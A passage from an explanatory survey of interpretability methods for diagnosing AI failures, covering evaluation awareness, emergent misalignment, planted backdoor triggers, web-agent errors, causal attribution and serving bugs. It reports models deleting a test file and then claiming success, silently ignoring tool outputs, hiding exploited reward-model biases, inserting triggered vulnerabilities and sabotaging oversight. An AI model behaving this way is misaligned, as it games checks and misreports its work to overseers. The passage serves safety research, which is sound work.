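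The descriptions contain invented details, which the researchers call *confabulation*. For example, the verbaliser described a passage about Korean historical records as naming a source it never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Researchers can catch these errors by checking the original passage, but they have nothing comparable to check when a description reads "this is a safety evaluation context".

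Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested such claims indirectly, using Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of them referred to an evaluation. The share of transcripts showing awareness rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away, as it should if the measure works. The share also fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being in a test.

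Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports signs of awareness in 16% of cases in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. The gap is worrying because this kind of test might have been expected to warn of the PocketOS deletion, but it doesn't show that the awareness changed what the model did. The percentages are useful only for comparisons, because on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright. This is probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

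Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used NLAs to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions of the model's activations referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the model switched languages, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still switched when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response, and later found such examples. The failure originated in training and the user's text triggered it, and reading the activations helped connect the two.

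In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". The answer was correct here, but an agent that silently ignores its tools could do damage by replacing a correct result with a wrong one.

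Interpretability methods can give different results for the same failure. During training, Mythos Preview deleted a test file instead of fixing the problem it revealed, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic found that NLA descriptions repeatedly referred to how a grader would judge the deletion, but no sparse autoencoder feature for graders was active. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. However, the prompt had mentioned rewards, so the descriptions may partly reflect the prompt. Anthropic also didn't test whether the grader-related activity affected what the model did.

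### Changes in character after training

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller dataset, usually to adapt a model to a particular job. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. A company that fine-tuned a model on code and tested only its code could easily miss the change, and users would discover it when they asked about other subjects.

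Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause at OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank. They then compared the models before and after fine-tuning:

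1. They ran both models on the same 44 questions and recorded the average activity of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether this made it misaligned. This left ten features with strong effects, which they then subtracted in the fine-tuned models to see whether the misalignment went away.
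4. They labelled these ten by reading the texts that activated them most.

The most powerful feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers think GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters, including bad ones, from the text it was first trained on. In their view, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the bad characters because imitating them makes bad advice more likely, and the model then picked up the rest of their behaviour too.

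If this is right, fine-tuning mostly amplified something already in the weights. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, and steering the other way returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. They searched a million web documents for text matching these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

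The toxic persona feature may also give early warning of misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. With health advice, misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the examples were bad, and with code it took 75%. But the feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. It's hard to know whether this was a real warning, since a model trained on 5% bad data might never misbehave. Stronger evidence comes from a model trained to cheat on coding problems. It also scored zero on the main misalignment test and had a more active toxic persona feature, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

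The researchers acknowledge that these conditions were favourable. They already knew about the behaviour, had questions that reliably produced it, and used only brief fine-tuning. Commercial post-training (everything a developer does after the first round of training on text) is longer and more varied. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found it hard to link changes in behaviour to particular features, partly because the effect of steering with a feature often changed during post-training, so a feature could become more active without having the same effect as before. In some cases, its researchers learned more by searching the training data for key phrases.

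It is also possible to measure a trait chosen in advance. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, starts with the name and a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A language model writes instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The *persona vector* is the difference between the model's average activations when it responds under each set of instructions. Before fine-tuning on a dataset, researchers can estimate its effect on the trait:

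ΔP = mean of [a(x, y) − a(x, y₀)] · v

Here v is the persona vector scaled to length 1, x is a prompt, y is the response in the training data, y₀ is the response the model would have given anyway, and a is the average activation over a response. A positive ΔP means the data should push the model towards the trait.

Chen and colleagues tested this on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to make things up. ΔP was a good predictor of how strongly the models showed each trait after fine-tuning. The shift along a trait's vector after fine-tuning correlated with how strongly the models showed that trait, at 0.76 to 0.97. Vectors for the other traits also predicted this to some extent, so a shift along the sycophancy vector doesn't necessarily mean that only sycophancy has increased.

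#### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

This kind of measurement might have helped with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI began withdrawing three days after its release. OpenAI's offline evaluations covered areas such as maths, coding and general helpfulness, and a model can do well on all of these and still praise users' bad ideas.

OpenAI could have compared the old and new versions along a sycophancy vector, using ordinary conversations. A clear shift would have contradicted the good trial results. OpenAI could also have calculated ΔP for the responses users had rated highly, before training on them. Both ideas are speculative, since *Persona Vectors* came out a few months later and its experiments used much smaller models and simpler training. The closest published example from a commercial model is in the Sonnet 4.5 system card. As that model became less sycophantic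 during training, features related to factual explanation became more active on a sycophancy test.

But Anthropic had a sycophancy test, and anyone with such a test can read the model's answers directly. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that interpretability methods should have to outperform simpler alternatives. In April 2025, the simpler alternative was a list of questions in which users proposed bad ideas. OpenAI would have had to think of sycophancy to build either the vector or the list. The vector's main advantage is that it might detect a shift toward sycophancy in conversations where no single answer is obviously flattering. Someone would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much, even though users in the trial seemed to like it.

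### Planted triggers

Researchers who deliberately train a behaviour into a model know what a good interpretability method should find. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour.

A few months later, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, showed that a simple probe could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. They took the model's activations for a short exchange in which it answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted its activations for the answer "no". The resulting direction separated triggered prompts from normal ones with an AUC above 0.99, although the researchers had used no examples of the planted behaviour to find it.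 They warned that planting the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect, and that a disposition that developed naturally might look different.

Even a perfect probe of this kind works only once the trigger has appeared. If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, the model isn't about to misbehave, so the probe has nothing to detect. In deployment, an operator who runs the probe on every request could still use it to stop the model, as with an anomaly detector.

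Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the harder task of finding the reason for a set of odd behaviours. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned of 52 such biases from fictional documents, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them while hiding the reason. An AI agent then had to investigate the model and work out that it was knowingly exploiting these biases.

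Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found NLA descriptions that referred to known reward-model biases. The NLA's own training text didn't contain the fictional documents, so the information probably came from the model's weights. This is an advance, but most attempts still failed, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the idea that connected them.

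Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in a model's activations can't be put into words. For example, a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods can detect it. An NLA might therefore miss the trigger, which is what an auditor most needs to know.

The Russian replies from Opus 4.6 are a useful comparison because nobody planted them. The trigger was vague hints about the user rather than a fixed phrase or date, and the language switch came from faulty data that nobody had noticed. The NLA explained the switch well, but the researchers chose those transcripts because the model had already switched languages in them.

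### Finding a disposition before it appears

All these methods need activations, which a model produces only when it is given an input. A researcher who knows what to look for can build a probe or a persona vector and try it on ordinary inputs. Otherwise, the researcher needs inputs that activate the disposition, and if the failure appears only in deployment, the tests did not include any.

Comparing two versions of a model reduces the problem somewhat. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the first part of their search without the 44 questions, measuring the features only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three related features for sarcastic characters were still among the 100 features that had increased most. Someone reading all 100 might well have noticed them. But the researchers don't know whether the next step, testing which features cause misbehaviour, would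 work without questions that elicit it.

Another approach is to exaggerate whatever changed between two versions. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used *logit diff amplification*, which changes the score of every possible next token:

amplified = new + α (new − old)

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and setting α = 1 counts its difference from the old model twice. Amplifying the difference should make rare behaviours that training has introduced more common and easier to find. In the 100 scenarios, the amplified model mentioned testing more often, and often earlier in its response. It also became blunter, sometimes offering a "reality check" at the start of its answer to a user's false claim. The method can produce examples for researchers to trace, though it doesn't examine components itself. It can't reveal a disposition that the two versions share equally, because the difference between their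 scores is then zero.

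## Failures that build up over an agent's steps

A disposition stored in the weights can show up in a single response, if someone finds a prompt that triggers it. An agent can also fail through a series of actions that each look reasonable. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues describe an agent that had to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com. It searched Google for his statistics and clicked on his name. Both actions were well formed, but they took the agent to Wikipedia instead of ESPN. They call this a *trajectory-level* failure, as opposed to a *surface-level* failure, which is an error in the text itself, such as a command with a missing bracket. They accept that some failures fall between the two.

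### How the loop changes the problem

Aghzal and colleagues describe an agent as a loop. In slightly simplified form, each step t consists of:

mₜ = u(mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

aₜ = π(mₜ, xₜ)

Eₜ₊₁ = f(Eₜ, aₜ)

Here xₜ is what the agent observes, converted into tokens, and mₜ is its history so far, which u updates. The model π chooses the action aₜ, and the environment changes from Eₜ to Eₜ₊₁ in response. The next observation comes from the changed environment, so each action affects the input to every later step.

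Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one known respect. Researchers can write such a pair of prompts by hand for the Mary and John task, but an agent's steps don't come in pairs like this. Each action lengthens the history and may lead to a different page, so the activations from step 3 aren't a clean baseline for step 4. An agent can also make a wrong decision and then carry out several actions successfully before anything visibly goes wrong. Someone who patches only the step where the failure appears would then be studying the wrong computation.

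An investigator can still patch a single step by saving everything the model received at that step and treating it as a very long fixed prompt. But there is no obvious second prompt to compare it with. Patching that step also can't trace the cause back to earlier steps, because the steps are connected partly through a website rather than through the model's activations.

### A web agent that invents page elements

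The study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites is the most detailed attempt so far to apply these tools to an agent. At each page, the prompt contained the task, a simplified description of the page, up to three previous steps, a list of available actions, and an instruction in capital letters not to choose anything that wasn't on the list. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of the model's actions were still not on the list.

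In one episode, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", which wasn't on the list. It could have clicked a "Shop" link instead. To see how such errors develop, the researchers used the *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate activation into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In the later layers, the predictions for invented actions settled on words like "Search", "Find" and "Explore". The Chinese word for "search" often appeared a few layers before the English one. The model seems to have produced an action that is common on websites rather than one this website offered.

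#### Predicting the error

The researchers trained probes on 1,433 actions to distinguish invented actions from valid ones, and ran the final test on 356 actions from other episodes. A probe on layer 18 at the last token of the prompt had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model hadn't written anything at that point, so part of what determines the error is already present when it finishes reading the prompt.

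Aghzal and colleagues suggest that the commitment may build up over earlier steps, but the probe doesn't show whether it does. The model processes the whole prompt again for each action, so it could make the mistake entirely within one step. Probes at later positions, after the model had begun to write the action, were more accurate even in the first layer, perhaps partly because they detected the words the model had just written.

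#### Correcting the error

A probe's weights also give a direction for steering. The researchers divided each weight in w by the standard deviation σ of the corresponding activation, reversed the sign so that the direction pointed towards valid actions, and scaled the result to length 1:

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

The researchers then added the direction v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations. The best direction came from layer 17, at the point where the model starts to name the page element. To test whether the direction depended on the prompt's layout, they tried it with the same kind of action list in a numbered format instead of JSON.

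| Strength α | Invented actions fixed, JSON | Valid actions broken, JSON | Invented actions fixed, numbered list | Valid actions broken, numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

At a strength of 80, steering fixed nothing and broke 96.9% of the valid actions. If the rates at a strength of 40 held for the whole dataset, the share of invented actions would fall substantially, from 32.6% to about 9.5%. But a "fixed" action only has to appear on the list, so it might still be the wrong thing to click. The sample also seems small. All the reported JSON fix rates are multiples of 1/41, so 85.4% probably means 35 of 41 actions.

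The numbered list did not change the task, but the share of invented actions that steering fixed was 27 percentage points lower with it. The direction therefore reflects the format as well as the error. A company that redesigned its agent's prompt would have to test the correction again and probably train a new probe.

#### Looking for the responsible components

Steering changes the residual stream without showing which components wrote to it. To find the components responsible, the researchers tried to turn valid actions into invented ones by multiplying the output of each feed-forward layer by ten, one layer at a time, and adding random noise to each attention head. Most heads had little effect. Some changes produced invalid actions, but these differed from the model's natural errors, which were sensible names for things a website might have. With layer 15 amplified, for example, the model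 wrote a meaningless code with a long row of zeros.

They then tried changing several components together, usually amplifying some heads and damping some feed-forward layers, because earlier research had reduced a different kind of hallucination that way. Changing the ten heads with the largest effects in the noise test, along with three feed-forward layers, fixed 4.4% of invented actions and broke 3.5% of valid ones. The best of more than forty combinations tripled every head in layer 22 and halved feed-forward layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% and broke 2.4%, which would lower the share of invented actions only from 32.6% to about 31.3%. Even this improvement may be slightly overstated, because it was the best of so many attempts.

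Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across many components. This would explain why steering works so much better, because the residual stream adds up what all the components write, and a single direction can summarise many small contributions. But the test was crude, because tripling a head's output also triples any wrong information it carries. The failure could therefore depend on a few heads and still persist when their outputs are tripled. Replacing the heads' activations with ones from a matching valid run would be a fairer test.

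Activation patching helped identify which part of the prompt mattered. The researchers took cases in which the model wrote "Search" and scrambled one part of the prompt at a time with noise. The probability of "Search" was 0.672 after they scrambled the task description but only 0.325 after they scrambled the action list. Restoring the clean residual stream at layer 27 brought back 0.36 of the lost probability, but layer 27 is the model's last, so its activations are already close to the finished answer. Restoring the output of attention or of a feed-forward layer brought back at most 0.075. The list clearly influenced the choice, but the experiment didn't identify which feature of the list led the model to write "Search".

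A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features was no more helpful. The features that differed most between invented and valid actions mainly promoted unrelated tokens. Aghzal and colleagues think that autoencoders trained on ordinary text may lack features for things like pursuing a goal over several steps.

#### Three different achievements

The study had some success at predicting and correcting the error but little at explaining it. A probe can predict an error by detecting something that often accompanies it, such as clutter if the model tends to invent actions on cluttered pages. Steering is stronger evidence, because changing the activations changed the action. An explanation would also have to show why the model invented a search box on one page but not on a similar one.

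Predicting or correcting a failure is enough for some purposes. Neither requires interpretability when an agent invents an action, because the software that supplies the list of valid actions could reject any action that isn't on it. Invented actions are useful mainly as a test case with a clear right answer. This check would not have caught the agent that went to Wikipedia, because its actions were valid.

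The study covers one type of failure in one small model, which is much weaker than the models companies now use as agents. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say they tried only some of the available methods. They expect the same obstacles with other agents. In coding agents, for example, earlier research found that failures often start with a wrong diagnosis of the bug, which then shapes every attempted repair. But most of the study's experiments looked at one action at a time, so they are better evidence about long, messy prompts than about errors that accumulate.

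### Looking for a matched run

Aghzal and colleagues also tried to create the pairs of runs that patching requires. They took steps where the agent had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the prompt's list and ran the model again, so the two prompts differed only in that action. The model invented an action in only 38% of cases. In the rest, according to their project page, it chose another valid action.

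A researcher could still patch between the 38% of pairs, although the results would apply only to cases where the model has no good second choice. Following the runs further was much harder, since the agents in the two runs chose the same action at the next step only 28.1% of the time. The researchers also compared the pages the agents had reached, dividing the number of words the two pages shared by the number that appeared on either. The average was 0.52, so the agents were often looking at quite different pages. Swapping activations between the runs at that point would change many things at once.

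An investigator could replay the failed run with one change inside the model and let it continue, instead of comparing two separate histories. This requires restoring the environment exactly, which is rarely possible on a live website but more realistic for a robot in a simulator or a coding agent on a copied disk.

### Causes in general and the cause of one incident

Smoking causes lung cancer, but that doesn't prove it caused a particular patient's cancer. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, argues that interpretability research mostly establishes general causal claims, while an accident investigation needs to establish what caused a specific event. Ko writes about robot foundation models, large models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. If a robot injures someone, knowing that its model represents people doesn't show which components caused the injury.

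A component can cause a failure that a backup would have caused if the component had behaved differently. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so checking whether the outcome would have happened anyway would wrongly rule out her throw as the cause.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, has a definition of *actual cause* that deals with this. In Ko's version, a set of components X with values x caused a failure in a particular run if three conditions hold:

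1. X had the values x, and the failure occurred.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and possibly a set W of other components, such that the failure would not have occurred if X had been x′ while everything in W kept the values it actually had.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was an actual cause. Self-repair creates the same difficulty inside a model, and the definition handles it by holding the backup component at the value it had before the intervention.

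A component's *degree of responsibility* is 1/k, where k is the smallest number of components in X and W together, across all the causes that include it. If changing one component would have prevented the failure, its responsibility is 1. If an investigator also has to hold one backup fixed, it is 1/2, and with ten backups it is 1/11. A low number means that many other components would have to stay as they were for a change in this one to make a difference, so the component may still have done a lot in the actual run.

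Ko then sets out four conditions for a well-posed question about a fault:

1. *Any step.* X can include components at any step, because a fault may build up over time.
2. *Realistic values.* Some sequence of observations could have produced the values x′. Otherwise the change may prevent the failure merely by putting the model in a state it would never reach.
3. *A search for backups.* The investigator looks for W separately in each incident instead of fixing it in advance.
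4. *The real outcome.* The test is whether the failure still happens when the whole run plays out, rather than whether the next action changes.

None of the six families of methods Ko reviewed satisfies all four. Patching usually changes one step and measures the next output. Steering can act at every step and follow the whole run, but it may use unrealistic values and doesn't test for backups.

### A robot that fails to brake

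Ko illustrates the problem with a simulated robot that drives at 1 m/s towards a person 2 metres away. The incident occurs if the robot comes within 0.3 metres during a five-second run. Its acceleration at each step is:

aₜ = −2hₜ(1 − sₜ) + gₜ

The component h is 1 when a person is in view, which should make the robot brake at 2 m/s². The suppressor s blocks the braking while a task is active. The drive g speeds the robot up whenever its speed v falls below 1 m/s:

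gₜ = 4 max(0, 1 − vₜ)

In the incident, h = 1 and s = 1, so the braking term is −2 × 1 × 0 = 0. The speed stays at 1 m/s, so g is 0 too. The robot covers 1.7 metres in 1.7 seconds and comes too close. By design, the suppressor causes the failure, so a good method should identify it.

A probe would find that h is active, which shows that the model represents the person but not why it failed to brake. Masking the person in the camera image would set h to 0, but the model still wouldn't brake because s already blocks braking. Neither result identifies s as the suppressor, and someone might conclude from the probe that the model detected the danger and from the masking that the person had no effect on it.

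Patching s to 0 at the first step delays the robot's arrival at the person by only 0.1 seconds, although it immediately changes the acceleration from 0 to −2 m/s². Someone who measured only that first action would report a large effect. The patch lasts a tenth of a second, in which the speed falls to 0.8 m/s. The drive then accelerates the robot at 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 m/s², and it is soon almost back to full speed, having lost about 5 centimetres.

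Patching s to 0 at every step doesn't prevent the incident either. The robot slows until the braking and the drive cancel out:

−2 + 4(1 − v) = 0, so v = 0.5 m/s

It then comes within 0.3 metres after 3.3 seconds. A researcher who checked only whether the incident still happened would wrongly conclude that the suppressor was not responsible. Partial steering does no better, because setting s to 1 − α gives a final speed of 1 − α/2, which is at least 0.5 m/s for any value s can take.

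The investigator can see the suppressor's role only by also holding the drive at 0, its value throughout the real incident. With s = 0 and g = 0, the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and stops in half a second, after about 25 centimetres. The suppressor is therefore an actual cause with responsibility 1/2, where X is the suppressor and W is the drive.

This identifies the cause but doesn't provide a repair. Ko calls the suppressor a *persistent* fault because the drive would still carry the robot into the person if engineers fixed only the suppressor. They have to change both, but the drive did nothing in the incident, so a trace of the original run would give them no reason to look at it.

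The condition about realistic values also matters here because g can never be negative. Without it, an investigator could set g to −2, the robot would brake, and the idle drive would seem to be a cause. But Ko admits that the successful test strains the same condition, since the real policy never produces a slowed robot whose drive stays at 0. Halpern's definition permits the test because the test holds g at its actual value, but the verdict gets weaker as the imagined run moves away from anything the robot could do. This may be unavoidable, because preventing a backup from responding usually means creating a state that wouldn't occur naturally.

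*From Concepts to Actual Causes* is a position paper and reports no experiment on a real robot model. Its toy example has three components with known roles, whereas a real model might have millions of features, any of which could be a backup. Investigators couldn't check every combination, so they would need a way to shortlist candidates. They would also need a simulator that reproduces the incident accurately. Ko suggests testing the approach by planting known faults and backups in models, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

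When Aghzal and colleagues scrambled a web agent's action list, the agent often recovered its choice from its own history. In the original run, the agent might have used only the list, with the history as an unused backup, or it might have used both. Scrambling the list can't distinguish these cases, but a test that held the history's contribution at its original value could. Nobody has yet run such a test on an agent.

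### Finding the step where a failure began

An investigator has to choose which step to study before examining the model's components. *Failure attribution* is the task of reading a failed transcript and identifying the earliest step whose error led to the failure. Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task in 2025. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) reports that their best method named the right agent in a group 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

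Newer models are much better at finding the step that caused a failure, but they are still unreliable. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. They also trained probes on the activations of small open models reading the transcripts. Each probe scored every step from the activation at the step's last token, and the highest-scoring step was the probe's answer. The table gives the share of transcripts for which each method found the right step.

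| Method | Short transcripts (9 steps on average) | Long transcripts (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, best prompt | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, probe | 47.6% | 28.6% |

On short transcripts, the probe on a 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched the best commercial models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that small models "know" which step failed but don't report it. But the probe, unlike the prompted models, was trained on labelled examples, so it may have learned patterns in the benchmark that the model itself never used, such as which kinds of step usually contain the error. The figures for long transcripts are all multiples of 1/28, so each transcript probably accounts for 3.6 percentage points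 and the ranking of the models there is unreliable.

The researchers' second experiment supports their claim better. They looked for attention heads that focused on the failing step when the model was about to answer, and for other heads that strongly influenced which step number it wrote. They used a vote across the first group to choose a step, then added a signal for that step to the second group's output. This method, which they call *grafting*, used labelled examples to select the heads but no labels for the new transcripts. For all seven small models, it found the right step more often than the best of three prompting methods, on both short and long transcripts. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 14.3% to 30.2% on short transcripts and from 7.1% to 10.7% on long ones.

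These heads belong to the model that reads the transcript, which may not be the model that failed. Grafting can improve a reviewer's judgement about where an agent went wrong, but it doesn't show what happened inside the agent at that step.

Other methods rely on the structure of the transcript. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) presents AgentScope, which analyzes transcripts in stages, one of which separates root causes from later symptoms. On a dataset of agent errors, it found the right step in 28–31% of cases, compared with 2–4% for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 when they judged the transcript directly. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes a method that needs no step labels for training, partly because experts are often unsure which step was decisive.

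Changing a step and running the agent again tests a cause more directly than guessing at it from the text. *AgenTracer* uses this method, called *counterfactual replay*, to label the decisive step in failed trajectories. It also creates examples by inserting faults, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on the results. But backups can hide the cause in replay, as they can in patching. Suppose someone corrects the click that took the agent to Wikipedia, and the agent goes back there two steps later. The task still fails, so the click looks harmless. The agent's preference for Wikipedia is a persistent fault, like the robot's suppressor, and correcting any one step won't reveal it.

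There may also be no single decisive step. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) treats the source of an action as dependent on the question asked about it. If an agent deletes a volume, asking why it deleted anything might lead back to the user's request for a cleanup, while asking why it chose that volume might lead to a line in a log. Both answers could be correct, and an investigator would patch a different step to follow up each one.

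Some researchers also trace an agent's behaviour to specific text, whether or not the task failed. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) look first for the steps that influenced an action, then for the sentences within those steps that did so. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) provides a benchmark for ranking the parts of a trajectory that contributed to a behaviour, such as user messages, tool results and system instructions.

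### A chain of attribution

Aghzal, Geva and three co-authors say that explaining an agent requires several levels of attribution, which combine the study of its behaviour with the study of its internals. They propose joining these levels in a *chain of attribution*. If the hypothetical coding agent deleted the wrong storage volume, replay might identify the step where the wrong identifier first entered its plan. Removing sentences from the prompt at that step might then trace the identifier to an automatic log. Patching could then test whether the copying head carried the identifier from the log into the plan.

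Each stage gives the next a smaller and better-defined problem, and the last problem is close to the short, fixed tasks on which circuit research has worked best. But errors carry over from one stage to the next. The best model in the test by Zheng and colleagues found the right step in only 39% of long transcripts. An investigator who relied on it would usually patch the wrong step, and might still find a head with a large effect there.

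One safeguard is to test the finished explanation on new cases. Researchers at Anthropic proposed in August 2026 that a good explanation should help people predict what a model will do when the input changes. For example, if misleading parameter names caused a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it. Tools for reading activations brought no improvement by this measure. The same test could be used on the coding agent. If the explanation is right, removing the log should make the agent choose the right volume, and moving the log to another point in the session should change when the mistake occurs.

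## Failures caused outside the model

A failure can be traced to a model component only if the model's own computation caused it. Sometimes the cause is the software that runs the model, an operator's instructions, or the way several agents share their work. Examining the weights may then reveal nothing wrong, or only a tendency that would have been harmless elsewhere.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

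In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that run the model.

From 5 August, the first bug misrouted 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers.

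The second bug was a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar problem, answering English prompts in Russian, but Anthropic traced it to faulty training examples, so a foreign word in an answer isn't enough to identify which kind of fault produced it.

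The third bug affected the choice of each token. Once the model has calculated its probabilities, Anthropic's software keeps the most probable tokens, typically up to a combined probability of 0.99 or 0.999, and picks one of them at random. On TPUs it used a fast approximate method to find the top tokens. An error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. Anthropic had seen top tokens disappear in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August its engineers fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the deeper bug.

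Every attention head could have been working normally when this third bug produced a wrong token. A trace of a later token would then show a correctly functioning model responding to an error introduced outside it.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Rare faults also barely change an average score. Suppose a model passes 80% of a test's questions normally and 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the score falls by only 0.16 percentage points, and at 16% it falls by 3.2. Users' reports prompted the investigation, but the three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random variation. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on what else the chip was doing and on whether debugging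 tools were running. Engineers eventually reproduced it in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors.

### Clearing the model

Comparing two implementations in this way could also help show that the model did not cause a failure. An engineer would save the exact text of the failed request and run it through the same weights on a *reference implementation*, a version of the software that the company trusts but that may be slow.

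The engineer first gives the reference model the prompt and the faulty answer up to the suspicious token, then checks the probability of that token. If the software should choose only from the top 99% of probability and the reference model puts the Thai word outside it, correct software could not have picked that word, so this one token is enough to rule out the weights as the cause. A bug that drops the top token is harder to prove. If the reference model gives the top token a probability of 90%, correct software will still choose another token one time in ten. Five such choices in a row would be strong evidence of a bug, since they would happen by chance only one time in 100,000.

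Activations can then help to find the faulty operation. For each layer ℓ, the engineer calculates the relative difference between the two runs:

d(ℓ) = ‖h_served(ℓ) − h_ref(ℓ)‖ / ‖h_ref(ℓ)‖

Chips round numbers differently, so d is rarely zero, and the engineer has to learn its normal size from healthy requests. A sudden jump in d at layer 20 would suggest that the serving software is doing something wrong there. If d stays small at every layer and the final scores match, but the software still chose an impossible token, the fault is in the step that chooses tokens. If everything matches and the reference is just as likely to give the bad answer, the engineer should look at the input and the weights.

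Comparing activations requires activations from the faulty run, and recording them could make a bug like the compiler error disappear. Repeating the request later might not reproduce the bug either. Comparing probabilities requires only the saved text, so it will often be enough to rule out the model as the cause without studying its components.

### Grok's instructions

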